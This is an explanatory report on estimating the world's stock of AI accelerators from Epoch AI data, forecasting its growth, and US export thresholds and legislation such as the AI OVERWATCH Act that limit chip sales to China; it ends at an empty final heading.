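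Moving wafer production itself to Intel or Samsung would matter more, because a count based on TSMC's output would then miss entire chips. Regulators would need reports from three manufacturers instead of one, but all three are based in the United States or countries allied or closely aligned with it. They also all buy their extreme ultraviolet machines from ASML, and the memory would still come from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron.

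## Estimating the world's stock of AI chips

No government or company publishes a count of the world's AI chips. Suppliers' production records would give a good count, but they are private, so outsiders have to estimate it from company accounts, reported prices and occasional remarks by executives. The most complete public attempt is a database that Epoch AI announced in January 2026 in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold accelerators with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

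### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its revenue from data-centre computing every quarter, separately from networking. Epoch AI subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services, then uses what Nvidia tells investors to split the rest among chip models. It divides each model's revenue by an average price to estimate the number sold. For example, Nvidia earned $11 billion from Blackwell in the quarter that ended in January 2025. At $37,000 per GPU, that is about 300,000 GPUs. Two of that quarter's three months fell in 2024, so the database shows about 200,000 for the last calendar quarter of 2024.

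The price is the weakest part of this calculation. The model attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the H100 and H200, which is 5 million GPUs at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000. Outsiders can rarely check such estimates, but in October 2025 Jensen Huang said Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. The model's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Adding up the top of its 90% range for every quarter gives only 2.97 million Blackwells, so the ranges for Nvidia are probably a little too narrow. The uncertainty is larger for Rubin. At the earlier guesses of $60,000 to $100,000 per GPU, its first $20 billion of sales comes to between 1.8 and 2.9 million H100-equivalents.

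Epoch AI uses the same method for AMD, with less information. For TPUs, it starts with the AI chip revenue that Broadcom reports and estimates how much of it comes from Google. It then estimates the price Google pays by adding Broadcom's margin to the cost of a TPU's parts. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* gives AI chip revenue of $16.7 billion for Broadcom's third fiscal quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts TPU shipments in that quarter at roughly 800,000. Broadcom sells other AI chips too, so the average TPU must have cost less than $21,000. This method will get harder to use because MediaTek is now also a design partner, so Broadcom's revenue no longer covers every TPU.

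The estimates are weakest for Amazon's Trainium chips. In January 2026 the database listed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips for 2024 and 2025, a figure inferred from large data centres and a few analysts' reports. Epoch AI wrote in a note that it was "relatively confident" of more than 2 million. Amazon reported 1.4 million in its next results, so the estimate was nearly 80% too high. The current method relies mainly on a disclosure from Amazon.

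Epoch AI combines outside analysts' estimates of Huawei's chip production. Output is easier to estimate for Cambricon, another Chinese designer, because its annual report lists how many units it made and sold.

The table adds up the quarterly estimates published in January 2026. The estimates start in 2022 for Nvidia and Google and in 2024 for the others, and end between September and December 2025.

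| Designer | Chips (millions) | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share of computing power | Example of a 90% range, third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 9.5 | 11.4 | 63% | B200: 298,000–404,000 |
| Google | 5.7 | 3.1 | 17% | Ironwood: 24,000–78,000 |
| Amazon | 3.5 | 1.9 | 10% | None given |
| AMD | 0.8 | 1.0 | 6% | MI325X: 8,000–36,000 |
| Huawei | 1.25 | 0.7 | 4% | Ascend 910C: 125,000–175,000 |
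| Total | 20.7 | 18.1 | 100% | |

Epoch AI warns readers not to take Huawei's seemingly narrow range too literally, because no revenue model supports it. Using Amazon's own figure for Trainium2 lowers the estimate for Amazon to 1.1 million H100-equivalents and reduces the world total by 4%. Errors of this kind affect the estimate for a single company much more than the world total, because Nvidia makes up most of that total.

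### What counts as one H100

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines the H100-equivalent by peak 8-bit speed without sparsity:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's 8-bit FLOP/s ÷ H100's 8-bit FLOP/s)

Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, has a peak of 4.6 PFLOP/s and the H100 has 1.98, so one Ironwood counts as about 2.3 H100s. This conversion changes market shares considerably. Nvidia sold 46% of the chips in the table above but 63% of the computing power.

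Epoch AI chose 8-bit numbers because AI companies now use them widely for training and running models. It argues that the choice usually doesn't matter much, since a chip's speed tends to double when the numbers are half as long. That holds for the H100 but not for many newer chips. The next table uses the specifications from earlier sections to show how many H100s each chip is equivalent to by four measures. The H100 has no 4-bit format, so the 4-bit column compares each chip's speed in its fastest format of 8 bits or less with the H100's 8-bit speed.

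| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| Ironwood | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| TPU 8t | Not published | 3.2 (inferred) | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| Trainium3 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Rubin | 4.0 | 8.8 | 17.7 | 5.7 |

Measured by 8-bit speed, a million B300s equal 2.3 million H100s, the same as a million Ironwoods. Measured by 4-bit speed, they equal 6.8 million H100s, three times the figure for the Ironwoods. Epoch AI counts each B300 as 2.5 H100s because it uses the faster rack version. Rubin has the highest figure in every column. The TPU 8t is faster than the B300 at 8 bits and slightly slower at 4 bits, and it has the second-lowest memory bandwidth.

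Nvidia's H20 for China is an extreme case. It counts as 0.15 of an H100, so the 1.5 million H20s in the database add only about 220,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20 reads 4 terabytes per second from memory, slightly more than an H100, so the same chips would count as 1.8 million H100-equivalents if compared by memory bandwidth.

Epoch AI says its conversions are most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. In November 2026, Li, a researcher there, published an alternative index for running models that also accounts for memory and the links between chips (*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). By this index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). H100-equivalents are therefore a reasonable measure for a government worried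 about large training runs, but they would underestimate growth in the number of AI agents a country could run at once.

### Growth since 2022

Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022 to late 2025, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. At that rate, it doubled every seven months. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a lower estimate of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or a doubling every nine months, following roughly sixfold growth in 2023. The older figure is higher largely because it includes the 2023 surge, when Nvidia was scaling up the H100.

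The two rates give different totals within a year. If the stock of 20 million H100-equivalents kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would reach 66 million at the end of 2026. The newer rate implies that designers sold about 4 million in the last quarter of 2025 and would add about 29 million during 2026, for a total of 49 million. The lower total is the better guess, since it uses the more recent trend and implies growth close to the 2.6-fold that Li found.

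Growth may have slowed further during 2026, but Epoch AI says the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia hadn't booked any Rubin revenue by the end of July, and the $20 billion came in the following quarter. Computing power from Google's chips has been growing faster. The 800,000 TPUs that Broadcom shipped in its third fiscal quarter had the computing power of 2 million H100s, double the previous quarter's total. Those 800,000 TPUs had about two thirds as much computing power as all the TPUs in the January 2026 table.

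Counting chips in known data centres gives a partial check. At the end of March 2026, the sites that Epoch AI tracked held 5.2 million H100-equivalents, about 26% of the estimated world total of 20.2 million. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put its coverage at 44% of the world's AI computing power by September, across 86 sites. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which counts publicly known clusters, lists 460,904 Hopper GPUs in operation, about a tenth of the number Nvidia has sold. Most of the rest are probably in clusters that nobody has announced, though not necessarily to hide them. An inspector who relied on public information about data centres would miss more than half of the world's AI computing power.

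### Chips the estimates miss or misplace

Epoch AI tries to count chips when designers deliver them, but customers still have to install them. Installation took CoreWeave, a cloud company, about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. The delay can be longer because Nvidia may book a sale when a server maker buys the chip, before the data centre receives anything. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running if the delay was one quarter, and 12 million if it was two. The difference between these estimates is larger than the total computing power of Google's TPUs in the database.

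Retired chips matter much less for now. All the accelerators in the database from before 2024 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, so even if owners had scrapped every one, the total for the end of 2025 would fall by only 8%. Retirements will matter more if sales growth slows, because old chips will then make up a larger part of the stock.

The world total includes smuggled chips, because Nvidia sold them to someone, but they are counted under the wrong owner or country. Epoch AI estimates China's Nvidia chips from reported sales and doesn't explicitly model smuggling, so its figure for China is probably too low. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If smugglers had brought another 500,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, China's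 share of the world's 20 million would rise by 2.5 percentage points, which is small relative to the world total but large relative to China's 10% or so.

Epoch AI's estimate leaves out Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA because both companies make far fewer chips than Google or Amazon. That is reasonable for 2025, but the undercount will grow as Maia 200 and OpenAI's own chip enter service.

### Owners and users

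Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned the most, about a quarter of the total.

Ownership of custom chips is easy to estimate, because until 2026 Google and Amazon kept nearly all of theirs. Ownership of Nvidia's chips is harder to estimate. Nvidia says that large cloud companies account for around half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. For example, analysts had put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre sales. Had that share stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia would have received a shrinking part of Meta's spending while Meta was expanding its AI data centres, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. The adjustment is sensible, but the ownership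 figures depend heavily on judgements like this.

Companies often use AI chips they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates use separately from ownership. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, three times as much as a year earlier. To convert this capacity into a number of chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes that OpenAI's new capacity each year contains the same mix of GPUs that Nvidia was selling, then divides the power by the server power draw per GPU.

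| AI developer | H100-equivalents used at the end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Disclosed power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1 to 2.5 million | An estimated share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Reported power, spending and known data centres |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Probably less than OpenAI | An estimated share of Meta's 2.3 million |
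| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.6 to 0.7 million | Its data centres in Memphis |

These figures come from Epoch AI, with the range for DeepMind taken from its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. DeepMind's range is wide because Google also uses its chips for cloud customers, search and advertising, and doesn't publish the split. Anthropic's figure is uncertain because it includes about 500,000 H100-equivalents at Project Rainier. That would take around 740,000 Trainium2 chips, but Amazon has confirmed only "500,000+" there.

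OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20% to 30% of the computing power in operation, and all five developers probably used less than half. Much of the range comes from the installation delay. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents are 11% of the world total if 16 million were running and 14% if 12 million were. The remaining chips run recommendation systems, smaller companies' models, image and video generators, and scientific models, among other uses.

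The leading developers' share is probably rising. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending has been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI. If the two companies had 20% of the world's computing power and quadrupled theirs each year while the world's total tripled, Epoch AI calculates that their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. Rules for a handful of developers would then cover most of the world's AI computing power, which they don't today.

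A list of owners would not be enough to enforce such rules. SpaceX owns the Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, but in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of it. A register of chips, their locations and their owners would not have changed, even though a different company was now using the chips.

### From a roadmap to a forecast

To forecast the stock, an analyst multiplies the number of chips that designers will deliver by the performance of each chip, and allows for the time it takes to install them:

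computing power in operation = chips delivered before the installation delay × H100-equivalents per chip

The analyst does this for each chip model and adds up the results. Roadmaps don't give the number of chips, so the analyst usually estimates it from suppliers' capacity or buyers' spending plans.

Suppose Nvidia delivers 4 million Rubin GPUs in 2027, a million in each quarter. Each is equivalent to 8.8 H100s, so together they add 35 million H100-equivalents. If installation takes a quarter, the last million won't run until 2028, and only 26.5 million H100-equivalents will be in use by the end of 2027. Suppose also that a million of the 4 million are Rubin Ultra chips. If these are twice as fast as Rubin, as announced, deliveries for the year rise to 44 million H100-equivalents. If SemiAnalysis is right that Nvidia has halved the Rubin Ultra design, deliveries stay at 35 million, and a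 forecast based on the original roadmap would be about 25% too high, even with the right number of chips.

### Two forecasts and what followed

In August 2024, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which estimated how large a training run could be by the end of the decade, given limits on electric power, chip production, training data and the time it takes to move data between chips. They concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, 2,000 times the 10^26 FLOP example used earlier. Power was the tightest limit. Chip production alone would allow a run of about 9 × 10^29 FLOP on the equivalent of 100 million H100s, with a range of 20 to 400 million. They expected advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory to be the main constraints on chip production.

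It is too early to judge a forecast for 2030, but chip sales have so far grown faster than it requires. If the largest developer used a fifth of the world's chips for one run, a run on 100 million H100-equivalents would require a world stock of 500 million. For the stock to grow from 49 million at the end of 2026 to 500 million by the end of 2030, annual sales would have to grow by a little over 60% a year, ignoring retirements. They have been growing by about 150% a year.

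Power supply has also kept up better than many people expected. According to the study, single data-centre campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts were likely by 2030. The record size for an AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. SpaceX is aiming for about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at its Colossus 2 site, which would need roughly 1.5 gigawatts at OpenAI's average power use per H100-equivalent.

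The other forecast is Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast*, which came out in April 2025 with the scenario *AI 2027*. Dean expected the world's stock to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. The table uses a constant growth rate between those dates. The last two figures on the right extend the current trend of sales growing 2.5-fold a year.

| Date | Dean's forecast | Estimate from Epoch AI's data |
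|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 10 million | About 9.5 million |
| December 2025 | 19 million | About 20 million |
| December 2026 | 43 million | About 49 million (extrapolated) |
| December 2027 | 100 million | About 120 million (extrapolated) |

Dean's forecast was very close for the end of 2025 and now looks slightly low. But nine months was not a very demanding test. Starting from 9.5 million, doubling every year would have given 16 million by December 2025, and growing 3.3-fold every year would have given 23 million, both within the error of the estimates. The end of 2027 will be a much better test, because by then the two growth rates would give forecasts that differ by about a factor of four.

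Neither forecast includes much about who will have the chips or what they will use them for. Dean expected the leading AI companies to take a growing share, and so far they have. But a good forecast of the world's stock can lead to a poor forecast of the largest training run, since a developer can use its computing power for many experiments, or for serving customers, instead of one big run.

### The tightest limit at the end of 2026

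For most of 2026, the evidence suggested that chips were running short before power, contrary to what Sevilla and colleagues had expected. If power were the main limit worldwide, delivered chips would sit unused until data centres were ready, and renting a working GPU would be much harder than buying one. Instead, CoreWeave was installing chips within weeks, Google's customers had reserved all of its TPUs, and SemiAnalysis listed TSMC's most advanced wafers and high-bandwidth memory among the scarce inputs. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), updated on 18 November, still describes demand as greater than supply.

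In chip production, wafers and memory now seem scarcer than packaging, because TSMC's customers can move some packaging to Intel but can't replace 3-nanometre wafers or high-bandwidth memory as quickly. Public data don't show whether wafers or memory are scarcer.

Power is almost as tight a constraint. A rack version of the B300 draws up to 1,400 watts and counts as 2.5 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre draws about twice as much power as its chips, which makes about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. If all 29 million H100-equivalents sold in 2026 were that efficient, they would need around 32 gigawatts. Rubin needs only about half as much power for the same 8-bit speed, so the 73 million that the current trend implies for 2027 would need about 38 gigawatts if all of them were Rubins. The new generation therefore lets computing power grow much faster than electricity supply,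 but it puts more pressure on the supply of wafers and memory. Even if chips are the main limit worldwide, a developer with a delayed grid connection may well be short of power.

In late 2026, The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rents, which could mean that this is changing. The cause might be weaker demand, or buyers running out of places to plug the servers in, and the two would have opposite implications for a forecast.

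In the longer run, money may be the tightest limit. Companies' capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. Once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, they can't keep quadrupling their computing power by taking a larger share. Epoch AI calculates that total spending would then have to more than double every year, even after allowing for better chips. It considers that possible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

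## US export thresholds and the chips designed around them

US export rules strongly affect how much of the world's computing power ends up in China. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has required a licence to sell the fastest accelerators there, defining "fastest" by figures on the chips' specification sheets. Nvidia responded to the first two versions of the rule with chips just under the limits, and for some AI work these were as good as the restricted ones.

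### The 2022 rule, the A800 and the H800

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed an export licence only if it met two limits. Its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the number format, had to be at least 4,800, and it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, met both limits, with a score of 4,992 and an NVLink connection that ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The Commerce Department included link speed because slow links should make a fast chip much less useful for large training runs.

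Nvidia kept its chips' arithmetic speed and slowed the links between them. The A800, which became public a month after the rule, was an A100 with NVLink cut to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, which followed in March 2023, also had NVLink at 400 gigabytes per second, down from 900 on the H100, but matched the H100's speed in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic.

The slower links were a mild handicap. NVLink connected only the eight GPUs in a server, and Nvidia didn't have to change the much slower network between servers. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s in about two months, according to its technical report. Its engineers arranged the work so that the chips kept calculating while data moved between them.

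### Total processing performance and performance density

In October 2023, Commerce dropped the interconnect limit and introduced two measures that are still in use:

total processing performance (TPP) = peak trillions of operations per second × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

The score uses the chip's speed on dense operations, and if the chip supports several number formats, the highest result counts. Because the speed is multiplied by the bit length, a chip doesn't score higher for doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long. An H100, for example, scores about the same at 16 bits (989 × 16) as at 8 bits (1,979 × 8).

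| Class in the 2023 rule | TPP | Performance density | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notice to Commerce, which may demand a licence |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notice to Commerce, which may demand a licence |

The performance density limit is meant to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. Without it, a designer could divide a fast chip into quarters, sell four chips that each stay under 4,800 TPP, and let the customer wire them together. Each quarter would still have the same TPP per square millimetre as the original.

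The next table applies the formulas to Nvidia's published speeds and die areas. The A100 is the 80-gigabyte version.

| | A100 | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed, dense (trillion operations/s) | 624 | 1,979 | 296 | 1,979 |
| TPP | 4,992 | 15,832 | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Die area (mm²) | 826 | 814 | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 6.0 | 19.4 | 2.9 | 19.4 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 2,039 | 3,350 | 4,000 | 4,800 |
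| NVLink (GB/s) | 600 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Class in the 2023 rule | Upper | Upper | None | Upper |

The new rule covered the A800 and H800 because they have the same TPP as the A100 and H100. It did not cover the H20, Nvidia's replacement. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold, so only the test for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 applies to it. That test covers chips with a density of 3.2 or more, and the H20's density is 2.9.

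Nvidia got the density that low by using the H100's die and disabling or slowing most of its arithmetic, because unused silicon still counts as die area. If Nvidia had put the same arithmetic on an efficient new die of 400 square millimetres, the density would have been 5.92, which would have put the chip in the upper class. The rule therefore favours a large, mostly idle die over a small, economical one. This makes the permitted chip expensive to produce for its speed, but Nvidia's margins were high enough to absorb the cost.

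Nvidia's two smaller chips for China, the L20 and L2, were equally close to the thresholds. According to specifications SemiAnalysis published in November 2023, about three weeks after the rule, the L20 had a TPP of 1,912 and a density of 3.14, and the L2 had a TPP of 1,544. Designing a new accelerator takes three to four years, but cutting down a finished one takes only weeks or months, so Nvidia has time to respond to any rule based on a few numbers within the same product generation.

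### Why the H20 was good at running models

The H20 is a poor chip for training. It has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, so the 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example would take 464 million chip-hours instead of 69 million. But Commerce had set no limit on memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 more and faster memory than the first H100s had.

To generate a token, a chip running a model with 70 billion one-byte weights has to read all 70 gigabytes. An H20 can do that 57 times a second and an H100 48 times, so a single user gets answers about a fifth faster from the H20. If several users share the chip, it can read each weight once and use it for all of them, which adds arithmetic but hardly any reading. The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users and some 2,100 tokens a second in total, while the H100 can serve about 295 users and produce roughly 14,100 tokens a second before reaching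 its limit.

By this calculation, the H20 is better than the H100 for small groups of users but nearly seven times slower for very large groups. Long prompts and long chains of reasoning shift the comparison towards the H20, because a chip must also store and read a separate cache for each user. After loading the model, the H20 has 26 gigabytes left for these caches and the H100 has 10. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that the H20 would run large language models more than 20% faster than the H100, which fits memory-bound workloads but not every workload.

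### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025 the second Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20, or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and purchase commitments. In July the government said it would grant licences after all, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the licensed sales.

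Few sales followed. China's government told companies not to buy the H20, officially because of security concerns. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) says the more likely reasons were to protect Chinese chipmakers and to press the US to allow sales of a better chip. If China was pressing for a better chip, it succeeded in December 2025, when President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's TPP.

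### The January 2026 rule

Nvidia had been designing chips to fit Commerce's limits, but in January 2026 Commerce set new limits based on chips that already existed. Its new rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X barely qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies easily, while the B200 and B300 exceed both limits.

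Shipments of a chip to China also may not exceed half of its US sales. An independent US laboratory must test the chips before export, and exporters must certify, among other things, that buyers screen their own customers to exclude the Chinese military. The US Treasury collects a 25% tariff before the chips reach China.

The cap still allowed nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, according to Khawam, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so this would have added around 45% to the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were in China at the end of 2025. In principle, 900,000 chips could finish the 10^26 FLOP run in a little over three days. But the cap depends on US sales of the same chip, so it can barely grow once American buyers have moved on to Blackwell and Rubin.

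In practice, both governments delayed the trade. China told its technology companies to pause orders, then gave some of them conditional approval while reportedly requiring them to also buy Chinese chips. US licensing terms caused further delays. By December 2026, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). It still made $2.4 billion there in one quarter from less advanced chips, about 2% of its revenue.

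### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Members of Congress from both parties objected to leaving these decisions to the president. The proposed AI OVERWATCH Act would write chip limits into law and give Congress a say over licences. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. In June the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, offered the measure as an addition to the annual defence bill. His text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), divides chips into two classes.

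A chip is "covered" if Commerce's export list already controls it, or if it meets any one of these tests:

| Test | Limit | H20 | Result for the H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP alone | 4,800 | 2,368 | Below |
| TPP, with a density of at least 1.6 | 2,400 | 2,368 | Below |
| TPP, with a density of at least 3.2 | 1,600 | 2,368, density 2.9 | Density too low |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,400 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s | Covered |
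| Interconnect bandwidth | 1,100 GB/s | 900 GB/s | Below |
| Memory and interconnect combined | 1,700 GB/s | 4,900 GB/s | Covered |

By Nvidia's specifications, the memory tests capture the H20 by a wide margin, though Khawam wrote only that they "may". Even the A100 from 2020 exceeds the memory limit. The separate interconnect test does not capture the H20, which stays below 1,100 gigabytes per second even if its ordinary server connection (about 128 gigabytes per second) is added to NVLink.

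Commerce would have to send Congress the application 30 days, or 60 days in summer, before licensing a covered chip for China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba. It would have to certify that the buyer doesn't support the country's military or intelligence services, and that the sale doesn't reduce the supply of chips or high-bandwidth memory for Americans. It would also have to make a certification about the US lead in "total nationally-installed processing power capacity". For that, Commerce would almost certainly need an estimate of how many accelerators each country has, and public estimates for China are uncertain.

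Commerce would have to refuse every licence for the faster class of chips, called "restricted". A chip is restricted if its TPP is at least 21,000, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 21. The density threshold blocks the workaround of selling half of a B200, with one die instead of two. That chip would have a TPP of only 18,000, but its die would measure roughly 800 square millimetres, so its density would be about 22 and it would still be restricted.

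For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the restricted class starts much lower, at the three TPP tests for covered chips. The H200, with a TPP of 15,832, avoids this lower threshold because it went on sale before then, but a new chip with the same TPP would be banned.

| Chip | TPP | Class in the June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | Covered, because of its memory |
| H200 | 15,832 | Covered |
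| MI325X | 20,900 | Covered |
| Trainium3 | 20,160 | Unclear |
| B200 | 36,000 | Restricted |
| B300 | 54,000 | Restricted |
| Rubin | 140,000 | Restricted |

Whether Trainium3 is restricted can depend on when it counts as "first marketed for sale". Amazon began renting it to cloud customers in 2025 but plans to sell it to other data centres only at the end of 2027. If the phrase refers to the hardware itself, Trainium3 is a new chip and therefore restricted.

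The bill would also make some exports easier. American companies that Commerce has approved as trusted could install covered chips in most other countries without a licence, as long as they kept control of the chips and put no more than half of their total TPP abroad.

### From the committee to the defence bill

The spring and summer versions have the same limits but give Congress different powers. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Republican Jim Banks and five colleagues introduced in April, has the same 30-day wait but doesn't mention a vote. Mast's June text lets Congress stop a sale by passing a joint resolution within the 30 days.

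That power is limited because the president can veto the resolution. Congress has had the same procedure for arms sales since the 1970s. According to Khawam, members have introduced about 300 resolutions against such sales, and none has ultimately blocked a sale. The wait would mostly make chip sales public and politically risky. The ban on restricted chips would have far more effect because it doesn't depend on a vote.

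Senator Jim Banks presents the AI OVERWATCH Act as support for the president. His office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) says the bill "codifies President Trump's restrictions" on the most advanced chips. But David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied "Correct" to a social media post that called the bill an assault on presidential authority.

By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). Leaders then negotiated a common text. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, whose committee oversees export controls, gave the last approval needed. The resulting *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is dated 8 December and includes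 the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act on tracking exported chips, and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment.

The bill was not yet law as of 9 December 2026, but the Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) predicted that Congress would pass it within days. In 2025, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded negotiators to drop a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill, but this time the chip provisions were in the final House text.

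News reports describe two changes from the June text. The bill now also requires licences for remote access to AI chips, according to 中财网's *美国防法案拟禁英伟达Blackwell芯片出口18个月* (2026). The ban on Blackwell-class chips now lasts "at least 18 months", whereas the June text has no end date. The 18 months could be the length of the ban itself or the period during which Commerce may not change the limits, which was 24 months in the June text. "At least" fits the second reading better, because the ban would then continue until Commerce raised the limits. Early reports gave no TPP or bandwidth figures for the December version.

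### What fixed limits do as chips improve

In the June text, the 24 months begin only when Commerce sends Congress a strategy for winning the AI race against China. The bill sets no deadline, but it cancels all existing licences for covered chips and forbids new ones until two weeks after Congress receives the strategy. An administration that wants to sell H200s therefore has reason to deliver it quickly. If it did so in March 2027, the limits would stay fixed until March 2029, after the end of Trump's term. Commerce could then change them only after consulting Congress, finding no harm to national security and winning a majority vote among the agencies that oversee export policy.

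Commerce could still tighten the rules for covered chips during that time. The class includes everything on Commerce's export list, so adding a chip to the list would apparently bring it under the law too. The lock mostly prevents Commerce from loosening the limits and from moving more chips into the restricted class.

The limit of 4,800 has not changed since 2022. It was then just below the A100's TPP and less than a third of the H100's, and it is now 3.4% of Rubin's. The limit of 21,000 is becoming outdated just as fast. In January 2026, the TPP of Nvidia's best chip, the B300, was 2.6 times that limit, and by the end of the year Rubin's was 6.7 times the limit. Nvidia's highest TPP grew by 72% a year from the H100 to Rubin. At that rate, its best chip in 2028 would have a TPP of around 410,000, about 20 times the 21,000 limit.

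If the United States wants to stay ahead of China, a fixed limit on the speed of exported chips works better every year, because American companies can move to faster chips and Chinese buyers can't. If it wants to keep China below some absolute level of capability, the limit has to be low enough from the start, and the number of chips sold matters as much as their speed. A limit that rises with the best US chip keeps the ratio between that chip and the best one China can buy constant, but it lets China train larger models more cheaply each year.

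A limit that never rises also starts to cover ordinary products. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, has a TPP of about 6,700. The bill exempts chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, although Commerce's rules still require a licence for a card as fast as the 5090. Once Chinese companies can make enough chips above a limit, the limit no longer keeps anything from China and only costs American companies sales. Huawei's best accelerators already have a TPP above 4,800, though the company can't make nearly as many as Chinese developers want.

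Nvidia could still design around the June limits. The restricted class has no bandwidth test, so a new chip with the H20's arithmetic speed and Rubin's memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second would be covered by the limits but not banned. It could read the 70-gigabyte model 274 times a second, nearly five times as often as the H20. Commerce could approve sales case by case, which would be a large concession on running AI agents, though the chip would be almost useless for training.

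Very small chips escape the tests altogether, because performance density doesn't matter below a TPP of 1,600. Ten chips with a TPP of 1,590 each would match an H100's TPP. If each had a memory bandwidth of 1,300 gigabytes per second and a link bandwidth of 350, it would stay below all three bandwidth limits, and the ten together would have almost four times the H100's memory bandwidth. Connecting ten times as many chips would be awkward and expensive, and Commerce could add them to its list, but the performance density test was supposed to prevent buyers from replacing one large chip with many small ones.

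### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

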